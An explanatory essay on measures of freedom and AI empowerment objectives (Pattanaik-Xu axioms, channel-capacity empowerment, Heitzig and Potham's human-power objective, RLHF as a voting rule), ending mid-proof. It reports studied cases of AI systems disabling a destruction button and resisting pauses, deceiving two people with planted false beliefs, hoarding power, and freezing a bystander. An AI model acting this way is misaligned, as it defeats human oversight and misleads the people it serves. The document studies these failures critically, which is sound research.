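Pattanaik and Xu call counting a "naive principle", and their own example shows why. A person who can only take a train and a person who can only take a blue car are equally free, because neither has a choice. If both can also take a red car, independence implies that they are still equally free, although the first can now choose between a train and a car while the second can choose only the colour of the car. Counting also implies that a choice of ten trains that differ only in colour offers more freedom than a choice of a train, a bus and a bike.

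Van Hees (2004) writes in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that the two economists saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. It becomes a real one if we add a fourth axiom, that choosing between a train and a red car offers more freedom than choosing between a blue car and a red car. No ranking satisfies all four axioms, so anyone who finds the fourth obvious must give up one of the other three.

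Pattanaik and Xu would give up independence, because it doesn't allow the freedom a red car adds to depend on which options are already available. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, also doubts the no-choice axiom. If one person's only option includes enough food and basic liberties, and another's means starvation and severe restrictions, it is odd to call them equally free. Amartya Sen objects more generally that the axioms ignore what people prefer. Van Hees replies that preferences affect how valuable a person's freedom is, but not how much of it they have.

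### What the repairs cost

Economists have proposed many replacements for simple counting. Each handles some examples better but has a cost:

| Repair | How it ranks menus | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Adds up a weight for each option | Someone has to choose the weights, and ten colours of train still count ten times |
| Similarity groups | Counts groups of similar options | Similarity is all or nothing, so a train and a bus can offer as much freedom as a train and a glass of wine |
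| Range | Looks only at how far the options extend | Being allowed to voice only the two most extreme opinions is as good as being allowed to voice everything in between too |
| Best option | Compares the options the person likes best | A person left with only their favourite job is as free as one who could have any job |
| Best option, then number | Counts options only to break ties | One slightly better option outweighs any number of others |
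| Several possible preferences | Requires the best option to be at least as good under every preference the person might turn out to have | Many pairs of menus have no ranking |

The last repair justifies valuing variety without counting options. If someone might turn out to prefer either teaching or engineering, a menu with both is better than a menu with one. But the result depends on which preferences the designer considers possible. Foster shows that if only one preference is possible, this repair just compares menus by their best options. If every preference is possible, one menu is at least as good as another only if it contains every option in the other.

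Another natural fix is to measure how different the options are. Van Hees replaces independence with a rule based on distance. If two menus offer equal freedom and the same option is added to both, the menu that was further from the new option now offers more freedom. If one menu already offers more freedom, it still does after the addition, as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

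This leads to a contradiction, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose the options are holidays of one, two, three and four weeks, and a new option's distance from a menu is its distance from the nearest option on that menu. The no-choice axiom implies that {1} and {4} offer equal freedom.

- Add 3 to both. It is further from 1 than from 4, so {1, 3} beats {3, 4}. Then add 2, which is one week from the nearest option on each menu, so {1, 2, 3} beats {2, 3, 4}.
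- Now start again and add 2 first. It is further from 4 than from 1, so {2, 4} beats {1, 2}. Then add 3, which is again one week from each menu, so {2, 3, 4} beats {1, 2, 3}.

Measuring the distance to the farthest option instead also leads to a contradiction. Van Hees examines several such definitions and finds an impossibility result for each. These results don't rule out every measure of diversity, but they show that adding a distance to independence isn't enough to fix it.

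Some philosophers would abandon the project. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* uses a related impossibility theorem to argue that freedom of choice is not valuable for its own sake.

### Empowerment as channel capacity

AI researchers arrived at a similar measure while looking for a goal that could guide any animal or robot without being specific to one task. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv noticed that sugar helps a bacterium, status helps a chimpanzee and money helps a person partly by giving them more options. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available.

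They define empowerment as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what its sensors register some number of steps later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it is the most information that a sender can reliably get through a channel. Here the agent "sends" an action A and "receives" a later state S. The empowerment is

max I(A; S) = max [H(S) − H(S | A)],

where the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s) is the uncertainty about the later state, in bits, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. Empowerment is high if many different states could occur and the agent's action determines which one does.

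In a deterministic world each action leads to exactly one state, so H(S | A) is 0 and maximizing empowerment means maximizing H(S). H(S) is greatest when all n reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ n. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) give this proof in an introduction also titled *Empowerment*. Since log₂ n rises with n, ranking situations by empowerment gives the same order as ranking them by their number of reachable states.

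For example, suppose a person is in a lift with buttons for four floors.

| Lift | Floors the person might reach | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Every button works | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| Each button leads to its own floor or the next one up, with equal chances (the top button leads to the top or bottom floor) | 4 | 2 − 1 = 1 bit |
| Every button leads to a random floor | 4 | 2 − 2 = 0 bits |

In the second lift, the person can choose a pair of floors but not a single floor. Pressing 1 leads to floor 1 or 2, and pressing 3 leads to floor 3 or 4, so the lift is worth as much as one with two reliable buttons. Valuing the lift this way is better than counting the floors a person might reach. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem doesn't cover such cases, because it assumes that people get whatever they choose.

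The three axioms fix only the order of menus, so they don't justify using the logarithm. This choice matters when an assistant faces risk. Suppose the assistant can give someone five options for certain, or toss a coin to give them either sixteen or one. The coin toss is better if the assistant maximizes the average number of options (8.5 against 5), but worse if it maximizes average empowerment (2 bits against 2.32).

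### Many states that nobody wants

In a deterministic world, empowerment satisfies Pattanaik and Xu's axioms, so it also has the problem with coloured trains. How serious this is depends on what counts as a different state. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two actions have the same result if the agent senses only which page is open, but different results if it also senses its hands. They also note that an animal living in total darkness would keep its eyes if it could make a flash and see it, even if the flash was useless.

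*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how badly counting options could mislead an assistant. In its example, a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can enable either a board of seven switches or the actions that lead to the goals, but not both.

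With the board, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With real help, the person can reach one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or reach none, which gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximizes empowerment therefore provides the board, although the switches don't help with any of the goals. Counting only final states would not change its decision, because the board allows 64 and real help allows 5.

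This is a designed example, and the problem is probably less severe in most environments. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments in which every outcome was a possible goal, so that no influence was useless. They ranked 50 situations in each environment, once by empowerment and once by a measure that rises with people's ability to attain their goals. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) instead bases human power directly on the ability to attain a wide variety of goals.

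The switches meet the first half of the test for "misled" because the score rises while the person becomes unable to do anything they care about. Whether they meet the second half depends on how people use the measure, which researchers have so far tested mostly in small experiments.

### A coding assistant that stops early

An early experiment, *AvE* (2020), added human empowerment to the reward of an assistant that shared control of a simulated lunar lander with a human pilot. The idea was that a stable lander is easier to steer wherever the pilot wants to go.

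Later work mostly uses effective empowerment, which replaces the maximum in the definition with the person's actual behaviour. This is easier to estimate, but it measures something different. Someone who always presses the button for the third floor has an effective empowerment of 0 even if every button in the lift works.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) applies the idea to an assistant that suggests code as a person types. Writing predictable code gives the person little influence over the program, so the assistant should write that code and stop when there is a real decision to make. In the paper's method, a language model estimates the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) in an existing program, given the tokens before it. The assistant is then trained to suggest the longest continuation for which the product of these probabilities stays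 above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.95, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.5. The running products are 0.95, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.41, so the assistant learns to suggest three tokens.

The researchers first tested their assistant on 554 competition problems, using another language model as a simulated programmer. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher with their assistant than with one fine-tuned in a more standard way. They then ran a double-blind study in which 18 people each tried the new assistant and an untrained one that stopped after 20 tokens.

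| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | About 208 | About 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

This is good evidence that people like an assistant that stops at the right time, but weaker evidence for empowerment as an objective. The method estimates a rough upper bound on effective empowerment and uses it only to decide how much of an existing program to complete. The assistant never searched for unusual ways to raise a person's empowerment, so it could not have found anything like the board of switches.

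### Bystanders

Even if an assistant does empower its user, it may do so at other people's expense. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 5×5 gridworlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The user and bystander each walked towards a goal square and got a new one on reaching it. The researchers trained one assistant to maximize the user's effective empowerment over the next three steps and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then checked whether each assistant left the bystander with less effective empowerment than an assistant that acted at random did.

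The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander was worse off, with 100 layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Under the paper's definition, any fall in empowerment counts as disempowerment, so an assistant whose effects on the bystander were equally likely to be good or bad would score about 50%. Most of these figures therefore don't show a general tendency to harm bystanders, though the 96% does. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred goals treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move at random when it calculated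 the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to interfere. Its better record may come more from that assumption than from empowerment itself.

In one of the layouts with the most harm, the empowerment-maximizing assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant never moved the box to let them out because that wouldn't have helped the user.

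The assistant could instead maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of them and didn't change significantly in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. The sum gave both people equal weight, and the choice of weights is another free parameter. With more bystanders, the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

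## An objective for human power derived from axioms

Adding up two people's empowerment requires deciding what to measure for each person and how to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham try to settle both questions with axioms. They measure how well a person could attain each of many possible goals, then combine these numbers over goals, people, time and uncertainty into one quantity for an AI system to increase. The system does not try to infer which goal anyone actually has.

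The formula was proposed before most of the axioms. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposed almost the same objective and defended it with a few axioms and a table that matched each desideratum to a design choice. The 2026 paper proves how much of the formula follows from axioms and is unusually explicit about the parts that don't.

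### How well a person can attain one goal

A goal is a set of states that someone might want, for example all the states in which they are at home. The robot has a list of possible goals, a model of how the world changes, and a model of how a person with each goal would act, including their habits and mistakes.

A person's capability C for a goal is a number from 0 to 1. Under the axioms, it is 1 if the person has attained the goal, 0 if they have no chance of attaining it, and somewhere in between otherwise. Until the person attains the goal, their capability depends only on what it might be one step later and how likely each possibility is. It rises if any of those later capabilities rises, and it satisfies a version of the independence axiom. Heitzig and Potham then use von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to show that

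C(s) = F(E[f(C(s′))]),

where s is the present state, s′ is the next one, E is the average over possible next states, and f and F are increasing functions.

The axioms say little else about f and F. Heitzig and Potham considered adding stricter ones but found them hard to defend or complicated to state, and thought it "more honest to make a pragmatic choice". They chose the simplest functions, which give

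C(s) = γₕ · E[C(s′)],

where γₕ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Capability is then the probability of attaining the goal, with a small reduction for each step it takes. It resembles the reachability in impact penalties, except that it assumes the person's likely behaviour instead of the best possible route.

Other functions would give different answers. If f(x) = √x and F(y) = γₕy², all the axioms still hold, but a 50% chance of attaining a goal at the next step counts as a capability of about 0.25 instead of 0.5.

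### One person's power

The next step combines a person's capabilities for all their possible goals. Besides requiring that power rises continuously with each capability, Heitzig and Potham use six axioms:

- Neutrality: only the capabilities matter, not which goals they belong to.
- Independence: a goal that the person can attain equally well in two situations doesn't affect which situation gives more power.
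- Unreachable goals: adding a goal that the person can't attain changes nothing.
- Reliability preference: moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power.
- Delay invariance: multiplying every capability by the same factor never changes which of two situations gives more power.
- Additivity: if two parts of a person's life don't affect each other, the person's power over both is the sum of their power over each.

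The first three imply that power depends on a sum in which each capability goes through the same function. Reliability preference makes that function curve upwards, and delay invariance makes it C^ζ for some ζ greater than 1. Additivity then requires a logarithm. If a person can choose freely among 4 floors and 8 meals, they have 32 combinations, and a logarithm turns 4 × 8 into 2 + 3 bits. The person's power is therefore

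I = log₂ Σ C^ζ,

where the sum is over goals. The sum itself is the person's effective number of options, N.

Suppose a lift serves four floors, each possible goal is to reach one of them, and there is no discounting. The table gives the person's power in bits for three values of ζ.

| Lift | Capability for each floor | ζ = 1.5 | ζ = 2 | ζ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every button works | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
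| Each button leads to its own floor or the next one up, with equal chances | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Every button leads to floor 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Every button leads to a random floor | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1 | −2 | −4 |

For example, the second lift with ζ = 2 has N = 4 × 0.5² = 1, so the power is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Channel-capacity empowerment would give the four lifts 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits. The new measure also distinguishes the last two, because a lift that always goes to floor 1 is predictable.

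The axioms don't determine whether the second lift is better than the third. The second is better if ζ is 1.5, equally good if ζ is 2 and worse if ζ is 3. Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because the random lift, where chance controls everything, is then as far below zero as the working lift, where the person does, is above it. That symmetry isn't evidence about how much reliability matters to people. It also depends on the pragmatic choice of capability formula. With the square-root alternative, the same symmetry would require ζ = 1, which reliability preference rules out.

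The argument for the logarithm shows a mild sign of rationalization. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham called the choice "somewhat arbitrary", though they already listed additivity as a property they wanted. The 2026 paper makes additivity a formal axiom, which makes the logarithm necessary. This matters little in practice, because the next formula undoes the logarithm. They had better reasons for the power C^ζ, since they already required in 2025 that scaling all capabilities equally should not change what the robot does.

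### Which goals to count

Neutrality gives every goal on the list equal weight, so the measure of power depends heavily on which goals are listed. The only condition on the list is coverage, which requires every state to belong to at least one goal. A list with a single goal containing every state satisfies coverage, but everyone's power is then always log₂ 1 = 0, and the robot has no reason to do anything. A list that treats ten colours of train as ten goals also satisfies coverage, so it has the same problem as counting options.

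Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that someone could misspecify or manipulate the list of goals, since some goals come in many more variations than others. One remedy they describe is making every possible state a goal. This removes the list as a separate choice, but the result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world into states. They also hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals in general. That seems more promising than counting every state, but it would bring in information about what people want, which the axioms don't provide.

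### Weighing one person against another

To combine people's power, Heitzig and Potham use anonymity, independence and delay invariance again. They also require that a transfer of power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, as long as it doesn't make the second person the more powerful of the two. This excludes simply adding up people's power, as Yang and colleagues did for a user and a bystander. With an axiom about all-powerful people and another version of additivity, the result is

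P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum is over people and ξ is a free parameter greater than 0. When ξ is 1, each person contributes 1/N to the sum, and the robot tries to keep the total low. Someone with two options contributes ½ and someone with a hundred contributes only 1/100, so more options matter most to people who have few. Taking one of many options from a person is acceptable only if someone with equally many gains at least two, or if someone with twice as many gains at least five.

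Yang and colleagues concluded that there was "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". The anonymity axiom resolves this by giving the robot's owner the same weight as a stranger. That is a defensible moral position, but a company that sells personal assistants might reject it, and the theorem gives the company no reason to reconsider.

In 2025 Heitzig and Potham set ξ to 1 to protect a person's last choice. Suppose Ana and Ben have two options each, so each contributes ½ and the total is 1. If the robot leaves Ana with only one option, she alone contributes 1, and no number of options for Ben can bring the total back down to 1.

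But this protection fails once there are two beneficiaries. If Carla also starts with two options, the total is 1.5. Leaving Ana with one option and giving Ben and Carla five each lowers it to 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, which the robot counts as an improvement. The 2026 paper proves that a person's last choice is safe from any gains to k people who start with two options if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. Protecting Ana against gains to a million such people would require a ξ of about 20, and the robot would then consider almost only the least powerful.

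### Adding an all-powerful person

One of the axioms behind this formula, "disempowerment focus", is that adding a person with unlimited power does not change P. Such a person contributes 0 to the sum, and everyone else contributes more than 0, so adding any real person lowers P, however free they are. Two people with four options each have a P of 1 bit. Adding a third person with a thousand options lowers P to 0.997 bits. Adding one person with no choice, who contributes 1, lowers P less than adding five people with four options each, who together contribute 1.25.

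Philosophers have studied a similar problem about welfare. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* examines views on which an extra life improves a population only if its welfare exceeds a fixed critical level. Disempowerment focus in effect sets that level at infinity. Designers could make it finite by adding a constant for each person, which would not affect any comparison between situations with the same people. But the paper argues that critical-level views have repugnant and sadistic implications of their own.

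In Heitzig and Potham's model the list of people is fixed, so the robot can't act on its preference for fewer people. They expect problems of population ethics to arise in larger settings. If designers allowed the list to change, the robot would have a reason to discourage births, and deaths would raise P unless the dead stayed on the list.

### Multiplying every capability by the same factor

Delay invariance restricts the objective more than any other axiom. Heitzig and Potham use a version of it for goals, people, time and uncertainty, and each time it narrows a huge range of functions to powers or exponentials. It has some appeal, because it would be odd for the robot to change which of two situations it ranks higher if everything took everyone a day longer. The axiom also means that the robot doesn't take less care to avoid disempowerment just because the disempowerment is far off.

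The capability formula treats delay and risk alike. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting 69 steps has the same effect as a 50% chance of never reaching the goal. An axiom that sounds reasonable for delays therefore also has to hold for risks, where it is less convincing.

For example, a person might have either one goal for certain or three goals with a 50% chance each. With ζ = 2, N is 1 in the first case and 0.75 in the second, so the certain goal gives more power. This is sensible because the person can plan around a certainty. If every capability is multiplied by 0.1, the choice is between one goal at 10% and three at 5% each, and the axiom requires that the single goal still give more power. But neither case now gives the person anything to plan around, so they might reasonably prefer the variety. People's choices in Allais's problems suggest that many do give certainty special weight.

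The version of the axiom for people rules out a guaranteed minimum. It requires the ranking to stay the same if everyone loses five bits, so the ranking cannot depend on a fixed threshold. A designer therefore cannot make the robot give more weight to inequality once somebody falls below, say, two bits.

### Time, uncertainty and the choice of action

For power over time, the axioms allow three kinds of formula. Suppose P is either 2 bits at each of two moments, or 1 bit and then 3 bits. Ignoring discounting, they score as follows:

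| Kind of formula | 2 bits, then 2 | 1 bit, then 3 | Prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds up P | 4 | 4 | Neither |
| Rewards unevenness (η = −1) | 3 | 3.32 | Uneven power |
| Penalizes unevenness (η = 1) | 1 | 0.68 | Steady power |

Heitzig and Potham pick the last kind:

T = −log₂ Σ γᵣᵗ · 2^(−ηP),

where the sum is over moments, t counts the steps from now, and γᵣ is the robot's own discount factor. The axioms for uncertainty also leave three kinds of formula. Here they pick the one that penalizes risk, L = −log₂ E[2^(−ρT)], which is the quantity the robot tries to increase. Both choices are reasonable. But inequality between people was the subject of an axiom, whereas inequality over time is a preference that the authors state after the theorem. The line between what the axioms force and what the designers choose is therefore partly a matter of presentation.

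Disempowerment focus also has a version for time, in which adding a final moment of unlimited power doesn't change T, so adding any other moment lowers it. Two moments at 2 bits score 1, as in the table, but a history that ends after the first moment scores 2. Designers can prevent the robot from favouring an early end by making every history equally long or by letting final states continue forever, but the axioms don't require either.

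The order of aggregation matters too. Suppose one person has 3 bits of power and another has 1, and they either keep these amounts or swap them at every time step. The robot is indifferent between the two cases because P is the same at every moment in both. Heitzig and Potham also describe combining each person's power over their lifetime first, which would favour taking turns if, for example, ξ were 2. They give mainly pragmatic reasons for not doing so.

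Finally, the robot picks each action with a probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the action's score in bits, so it does not always take the best action. If β is 5, an action that scores one bit higher than another is 32 times as likely to be picked.

The table below shows which parts of the objective follow from the axioms and which parts Heitzig and Potham chose. The numbers in brackets are the values they used in 2025.

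| Level | Forced by the axioms | Chosen by hand |
|---|---|---|
| List of goals | Every state belongs to at least one goal | Which goals to include |
| Capability | C(s) = F(E[f(C(s′))]) | The functions f and F, and γₕ (0.99) |
| One person | The logarithm of a sum of powers, with ζ above 1 | ζ (2) |
| All people | The negative logarithm of a sum of exponentials, with ξ above 0 | ξ (1) |
| Time | One of three kinds of formula | The kind that penalizes unevenness, η (1.1), γᵣ (0.99), and combining people before time |
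| Uncertainty | One of three kinds of formula | The kind that penalizes risk, and ρ (in effect 1) |
| Action | Nothing about how strongly to favour better actions | The exponential rule, and β (5) |

### Menus, confirmations and commitments

Heitzig and Potham work out what the robot would do in several small models. In one model, it decides how many options to offer a person who sometimes picks the wrong one. If the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option, and ζ is 2, the robot would offer about 19 options, whereas a robot that maximized empowerment would add options without limit.

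With nineteen options, this person would get what they wanted only 53% of the time. With five they would succeed 83% of the time, but the robot scores that menu lower, at 1.8 bits compared with 2.4 for nineteen. For accurate choosers, the model implies a success rate of about (ζ − 1)/ζ on the ideal menu, which is a half when ζ is 2. So the robot limits menus, but how confusing they can get depends on ζ, an exponent chosen by hand.

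The robot also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person wants it to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If the robot obeys at once, it does the right thing 90% of the time. If it asks once more, both answers are right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time. In the remaining 18% of cases the answers differ and the robot starts again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person's capability is:

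| Confirmations | Capability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.891 |
| 1 | 0.964 |
| 2 | 0.958 |

The robot asks for confirmation once, because asking again would take more time and prevent few additional mistakes. In the 2025 version it asked twice, but only because Heitzig and Potham had not discounted the first round of questions. A small detail of the capability formula was therefore enough to change the prediction. Both calculations assume that the robot's objective includes only the person's current power.

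If the robot can commit to a plan, such as doing A when someone presses the left button and B when they press the right one, it will usually do so, because people who know how it will react can make better use of it. This result depends on the robot's model of people as well as on the objective. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model assumes that people expect the worst action the robot hasn't ruled out. They explained that they made this assumption to encourage commitments rather than to be realistic.

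### Pausing and destroying the robot

Heitzig and Potham predict that the robot will usually let people pause it but will disable a button that destroys it, because destruction would permanently end its help. In their example, a person's power is 100 while the robot is running and 90 while it isn't. The robot leaves the pause button enabled if it expects the person to want a pause less than about one time in eleven.

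That figure depends on a slip in the proof. The 2026 paper measures power in bits, and with ξ, η and ρ all equal to 1, its objective scores a power of y bits as −1/2^y. The proof uses −1/y instead. That was right in the 2025 version, which measured power in this model as an effective number of options. If the robot's help is worth d bits, the stated objective keeps the pause button on only when the chance of a pause at each step is below 1/(γᵣ(2^d − 1)):

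| What the robot's help is worth | Highest chance of a pause at which it leaves the button on |
|---|---|
| 1 bit | Any |
| 3 bits | 14% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% |

The more useful the robot is, the less incentive it has to let itself be paused, and this effect grows much faster than the original calculation suggests. The corrected calculation also gives the robot a stronger incentive to prevent its own destruction. Thornley's theorems describe agents that interfere with shutdown because they have preferences about whether they keep running, and this robot is such an agent even though its only objective is human power.

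### False beliefs and other unwelcome behaviour

In another example, from the 2025 paper, the robot gains by deceiving people. Two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect, and their choices determine how likely each is to attain a goal:

| Choices | Chance for each person |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
| One cooperates and the other defects | 1/3 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector |
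| Both defect | 1/6 each |

Each person does better by cooperating if they expect the other to defect, and by defecting if they expect the other to cooperate. If both have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects. But if the robot convinces each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate. With ζ = 2 and ξ = 1, each person contributes 1/C² to the total that the robot minimises. This total is 9 + 1 = 10 with correct beliefs and 16/9 + 16/9, or about 3.6, with the two false beliefs, so the robot prefers to deceive them both. It would prefer this even without the penalty on inequality, because the deception also raises the plain average of the two chances.

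This example meets the first half of the test for "misled". Every axiom holds and measured power goes up, but two people are acting on false beliefs that the robot planted. Heitzig and Potham suggest an extra penalty for false beliefs. They also say it isn't clear that such behaviour is undesirable, because it occurs only when it increases measured human power. That defence assumes the measure is right, which the example puts in doubt. The example doesn't meet the second half of the test, because Heitzig and Potham report the problem themselves and don't treat the axioms as a safeguard against it.

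The robot might also become more powerful than the people it serves. Suppose it opens a series of boxes full of switches, and people can read the labels on fewer than half of the switches. It hands over the switches people can read and keeps the rest, because handing over the unreadable ones would only delay opening the next box.

The objective can also be very protective. In one calculation, a person has a hundred options, and a pill that causes a permanent coma would add at most one more. The robot supplies the pill only if the chance that the person takes it at any step is below about one in a million.

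### The key and the door

The 2025 paper includes one experiment. In a small gridworld, a locked door blocks a simulated person from reaching a goal square. Only the robot can open the door, and it isn't given the goal, so it treats every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and get out of the person's way.

The experiment shows that a robot can learn a useful series of steps from this objective without knowing what the person wants. It provides little evidence about the axioms, because a robot that simply counted the squares the person could reach would have the same reason to open the door. The experiment also can't test the predictions that matter most, because it includes only one person, no buttons and no opportunity to deceive. The 2026 paper adds no experiments and leaves efficient methods and tests for later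 work.

### Why the robot maximizes only softly

Heitzig and Potham don't want the robot to take the action that scores highest on L every time, though that would be best if L measured human power correctly and the robot's model of the world were accurate. They expect errors in the model, and they write that their metrics "will almost certainly miss some subtle but potentially important aspects" of power. A robot that fully maximized L might drive those aspects to extremes. *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly warns that formal notions of power are "not necessarily appropriate as an optimization target" for an AI agent.

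The theorems show that certain formulas follow from the axioms, but the authors don't believe that a system that maximized the resulting objective would behave well. The axioms also don't determine a safe value for β.

Soft maximization gives only limited protection. If a harmful action seems ten bits better than the best safe one, a robot with β = 5 is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as likely to choose the harmful one, which is hardly different from full maximization. Lowering β would help, but it would also make the robot more likely to take actions it correctly considers bad. The 2025 paper notes that a robot with any finite β would sometimes flip a switch that destroys the world. It suggests that the robot could plan as if it will make many mistakes later, then use a higher β when it acts.

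Heitzig and Potham say the most important next step is independent red-teaming, in which outsiders deliberately look for failures. They want it to cover how designers train the world model, how finely that model divides the world, and how designers choose the list of goals. They specifically fear "wishful thinking", in which the robot's model or list of goals is inaccurate in a convenient way. For example, a robot that overestimated how well people choose would offer them longer menus, ask for fewer confirmations, and calculate that they had become more powerful.

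## Turning many people's preferences into one reward

Developers of language models usually try to learn what people want, which Heitzig and Potham's robot doesn't do. They show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the language model to score well on it. People often disagree about which answer is better, so fitting the reward model also determines whose preferences prevail. That makes it a voting rule, and researchers have begun to test it against axioms from social choice theory.

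### Fitting a reward to comparisons

The standard method uses the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each answer y a reward r(y) and predicts how often people will prefer y to another answer z:

P(y beats z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))).

Equal rewards predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that 73% of people will prefer y, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. To fit the model, developers look for the rewards that minimize the sum of

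log(1 + e^−(r(winner) − r(loser)))

over all the comparisons in their data. A winner that leads by 3 adds 0.05 to this loss, while a winner that trails by 3 adds 3.05.

The developers then train a policy, which is the language model viewed as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. They maximize

average reward − (1/β) · KL(policy ‖ base policy),

where the KL divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from those of the model before this training, and β is a free parameter. The ideal solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A large β therefore turns small differences in reward into large differences in behaviour.

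### Why this is a voting rule

The Bradley-Terry model can be read as a way to estimate a single true quality from noisy judgements. This reading makes sense when annotators are trying to spot the same arithmetic mistake, but less so when they have different values, because collecting more data will not make them agree.

Suppose five annotators compare every pair of three answers. Three rank them A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. An answer's Borda score here is the share of annotators who prefer it to another answer, averaged over the other two. The last two columns assume that the base policy was equally likely to give each answer.

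| Answer | Preferred to the others by | Borda score | Fitted reward | Policy, β = 1 | Policy, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% (over B), 60% (over C) | 0.6 | 0 | 38% | 5% |
| B | 40% (over A), 100% (over C) | 0.7 | 0.31 | 51% | 95% |
| C | 40% (over A), 0% (over B) | 0.2 | −1.24 | 11% | 0% |

Most annotators like A best, but B gets the highest reward, and with β at 10 the policy almost always answers B.

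The reward ranks the answers in the same order as the Borda score, and this is true in general if each answer can have any reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero, which happens only if each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual one. For B, the model predicts 57.6% against A and 82.4% against C, which average to the actual 70%. An answer's predicted average rises with its reward, so a higher reward always goes with a higher Borda score.

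The Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves. That may be what a developer wants, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. The result also depends on which other answers are in the comparison, so near-duplicates can affect it.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent developers first replace split votes with the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote. In the example, A beats two answers, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first, and the model learns to give a different answer than it would have learned from the original votes.

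### Two axioms for a reward model

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, ask whether reward models satisfy two axioms:

- Pareto optimality: if every voter prefers one answer to another, the reward ranks them the same way.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, it does so.

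When each answer's reward can be set independently, Bradley-Terry satisfies the first axiom. If everyone prefers B to C, then anyone who prefers C to a third answer also prefers B to it, so B has the higher Borda score. But Bradley-Terry violates the second axiom, because in the example above the ranking A, B, C agrees with the majority on every pair, yet the fitted reward puts B first.

Real reward models must score answers that nobody has compared, so they calculate each reward from a list of numbers describing the answer, called features, rather than setting each answer's reward independently. Ge and colleagues study the simplest version, a linear reward, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. They assume that each voter also ranks answers by some weighted sum of the same features.

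Their main theorem is that fitting a linear reward can then violate even Pareto optimality. It covers any loss that is lower for some non-zero gap between two answers' rewards than for no gap, and that is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. Bradley-Terry's loss meets these conditions, as does the hinge loss that many other classifiers use. More votes wouldn't help, since the theorem already assumes that every voter ranks every answer.

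### How a unanimous preference gets reversed

The proof builds an example in four steps. The numbers below are for Bradley-Terry.

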